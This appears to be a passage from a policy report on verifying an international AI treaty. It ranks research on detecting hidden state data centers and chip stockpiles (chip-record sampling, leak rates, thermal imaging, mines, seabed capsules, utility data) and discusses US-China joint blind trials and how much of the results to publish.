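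Intelligence agencies would be reluctant to disclose what they can do now, but they could more easily publish records of past searches. A useful record would list the secret industrial sites an agency was looking for before 2000, when it found each one, and which ones it learned about only when a government fell. That last group would be the closest thing to a count of the sites it missed. Readers would have to treat any statement about present abilities with caution, since an agency may want to deter potential cheaters or justify a larger budget.

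A better chip count comes second because disguising a building doesn't affect it. Inspectors could check owners' records by sampling. If they look for 300 chips chosen at random from an owner's list and find them all, no more than about 1% of the listed chips are missing. For an owner with 5 million H100-equivalents, 1% is still 50,000, so the largest owners would need samples of 3,000 or more. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, ruling out a hidden stock of 100,000 means accounting for 99.8% of them, and ruling out 10,000 means accounting for 99.98%. A count could therefore rule out a secret project with a million H100-equivalents, but probably never a single site with 10,000.

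Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the problem most likely to make an agreement fail, but they warn against concentrating research on it because progress may be easier elsewhere. This is another reason to work on chip records. They also suggest looking for the size below which no detection method could work, so that negotiators would know when to stop paying for better sensors.

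A study of leak rates could be cheap, and it might narrow the 60-fold range in the rates from Grimes. Historians could use government archives to list secret programmes, including those that never became scandals. If they examined 30 programmes, each with 1,000 insiders over five years, fewer than one would have leaked at the lowest rate and about 21 at the highest, a difference large enough for even a rough study to detect.

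The historians should count a programme as leaked if a rival government learned of it, even if the public never did. Checking this requires the rival's archives, which are only partly open. The count would also miss programmes that are still secret, so it would probably overstate the leak rate somewhat.

Thermal imaging ranks fourth because it would test one of the most likely disguises, an ordinary industrial building. To test Scher and Thiergart's idea that a data center's temperature stays unusually steady, a research group could take thermal images of 60 known data centers and 300 cold stores, smelters, chip plants and other round-the-clock factories. Imaging each site once by day and once by night in two seasons would produce 1,440 images. With 300 comparison sites, the study could show at best that fewer than 1% of such buildings have similarly steady temperatures. In a country with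 100,000 industrial buildings, that still leaves up to 1,000 false alarms, so a good result would justify a larger study rather than a search.

Modelling underground sites would show which mines are worth a closer look. If a mine's fans already move 400 cubic metres of air a second, using that air to cool a 10 MW data center would warm the exhaust by about 20 °C, while a 1 MW data center would warm it by only about 2 °C. Nobody has published a comparison of these increases with the normal variation in mine exhaust temperature, which depends on the depth of the rock and the machinery. Engineers could check the model against measurements at the underground data centers at Lefdal and Green Mountain.

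The seabed calculations also need a measurement, which a startup's planned test could provide. Teague and colleagues report that NetworkOcean wants to lower a 0.5 MW capsule into San Francisco Bay for an hour and claims to have reserved 2,048 H100s, although two California agencies have objected that it lacks permits. Teague and colleagues could estimate a capsule's hum only to within 15 decibels, but a hydrophone beside a working capsule could measure it directly within the hour.

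Utility data comes last because studying it would help mainly with sites in third countries, where the hider doesn't control the records. A utility could give researchers anonymous hourly data for its largest customers, including known data centers and cryptocurrency mines, to test how often a program mistakes one for the other. It could also put a fast meter on a real data center to measure drift in the training cycle that Kimpson and colleagues look for. The cycle drifts over seconds to hours as hardware slows or warms up, and their simulations may understate or overstate this drift.

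Research groups could start studying leak rates, thermal images and mines without government help. The two highest-ranked studies depend on data that governments and chipmakers have reasons to keep secret.

### Joint trials between rivals

Even a well-run American trial might not convince China, which couldn't know whether the hiders had tried hard enough. Each side also has an interest in overstating its ability to find the other's sites. A trial that both governments designed would be more convincing.

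Panda and James McKeon propose an expert verification exchange and advise preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They draw on nuclear history, where they see politics rather than technology as the main obstacle to verification. Harack and colleagues similarly argue that early research can improve the prospects for an agreement by lowering its costs and easing security concerns.

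The United States and the Soviet Union held such exchanges while they were rivals. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet scientist Evgeny Velikhov led a project to show that seismic monitoring could verify a ban on all but small nuclear tests, according to a biography from Columbia University. In 1986 their teams set up seismometers near the Soviet test site, although the two governments had no agreement to do so.

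In 1988, the governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. American officials had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding a 150-kiloton limit on tests. The measurements supported seismologists who thought the American formula for estimating yield, based on Nevada's rock, made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1990, both governments ratified the treaty that set the limit. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists in person (Steiger, 2019, *Joint Verification Experiment*).

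Existing channels don't yet cover this work. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, but it has no verification mechanism, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought together American and Chinese security experts to discuss AI since 2019. The group's latest proposals, described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, concern nuclear command systems, cyberattacks and a military hotline.

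A joint blind trial would suit the kind of exchange Panda wants. Each country could hide ten load banks on its own territory, and the other would search for them with its own satellites. Neither would have to open a real data center or reveal its chips. The results would still show roughly how good each country's satellites are. A country could hold back to conceal this, and the trial would then underestimate how well hidden sites can be detected.

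### What to publish

Any published trial would help evaders by showing them which disguises worked. More broadly, an article in War on the Rocks explains that the same advances in AI improve both monitoring and evasion, and that data collected for one purpose may reveal more as analytical tools improve. A utility that hands over customer records for a classification study also takes that second risk.

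Keeping the test results secret would offer limited protection, because a state that can afford a 100 MW hidden site can also afford to disguise a few buildings, buy commercial images of them and see what its own analysts notice. Secrecy would mainly hinder companies and smaller states. It would also prevent outside researchers from finding mistakes, and other parties to an agreement would have to accept the detection rate without being able to check it.

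Organisers could publish the overall detection and false alarm rates and give the results for each disguise only to the inspectors. That would keep the most useful information from evaders, though a low overall detection rate would still encourage potential cheaters. If organisers published only good results, anyone could infer a bad result from their silence after a trial, so they would have to decide what to release before they knew the outcome.
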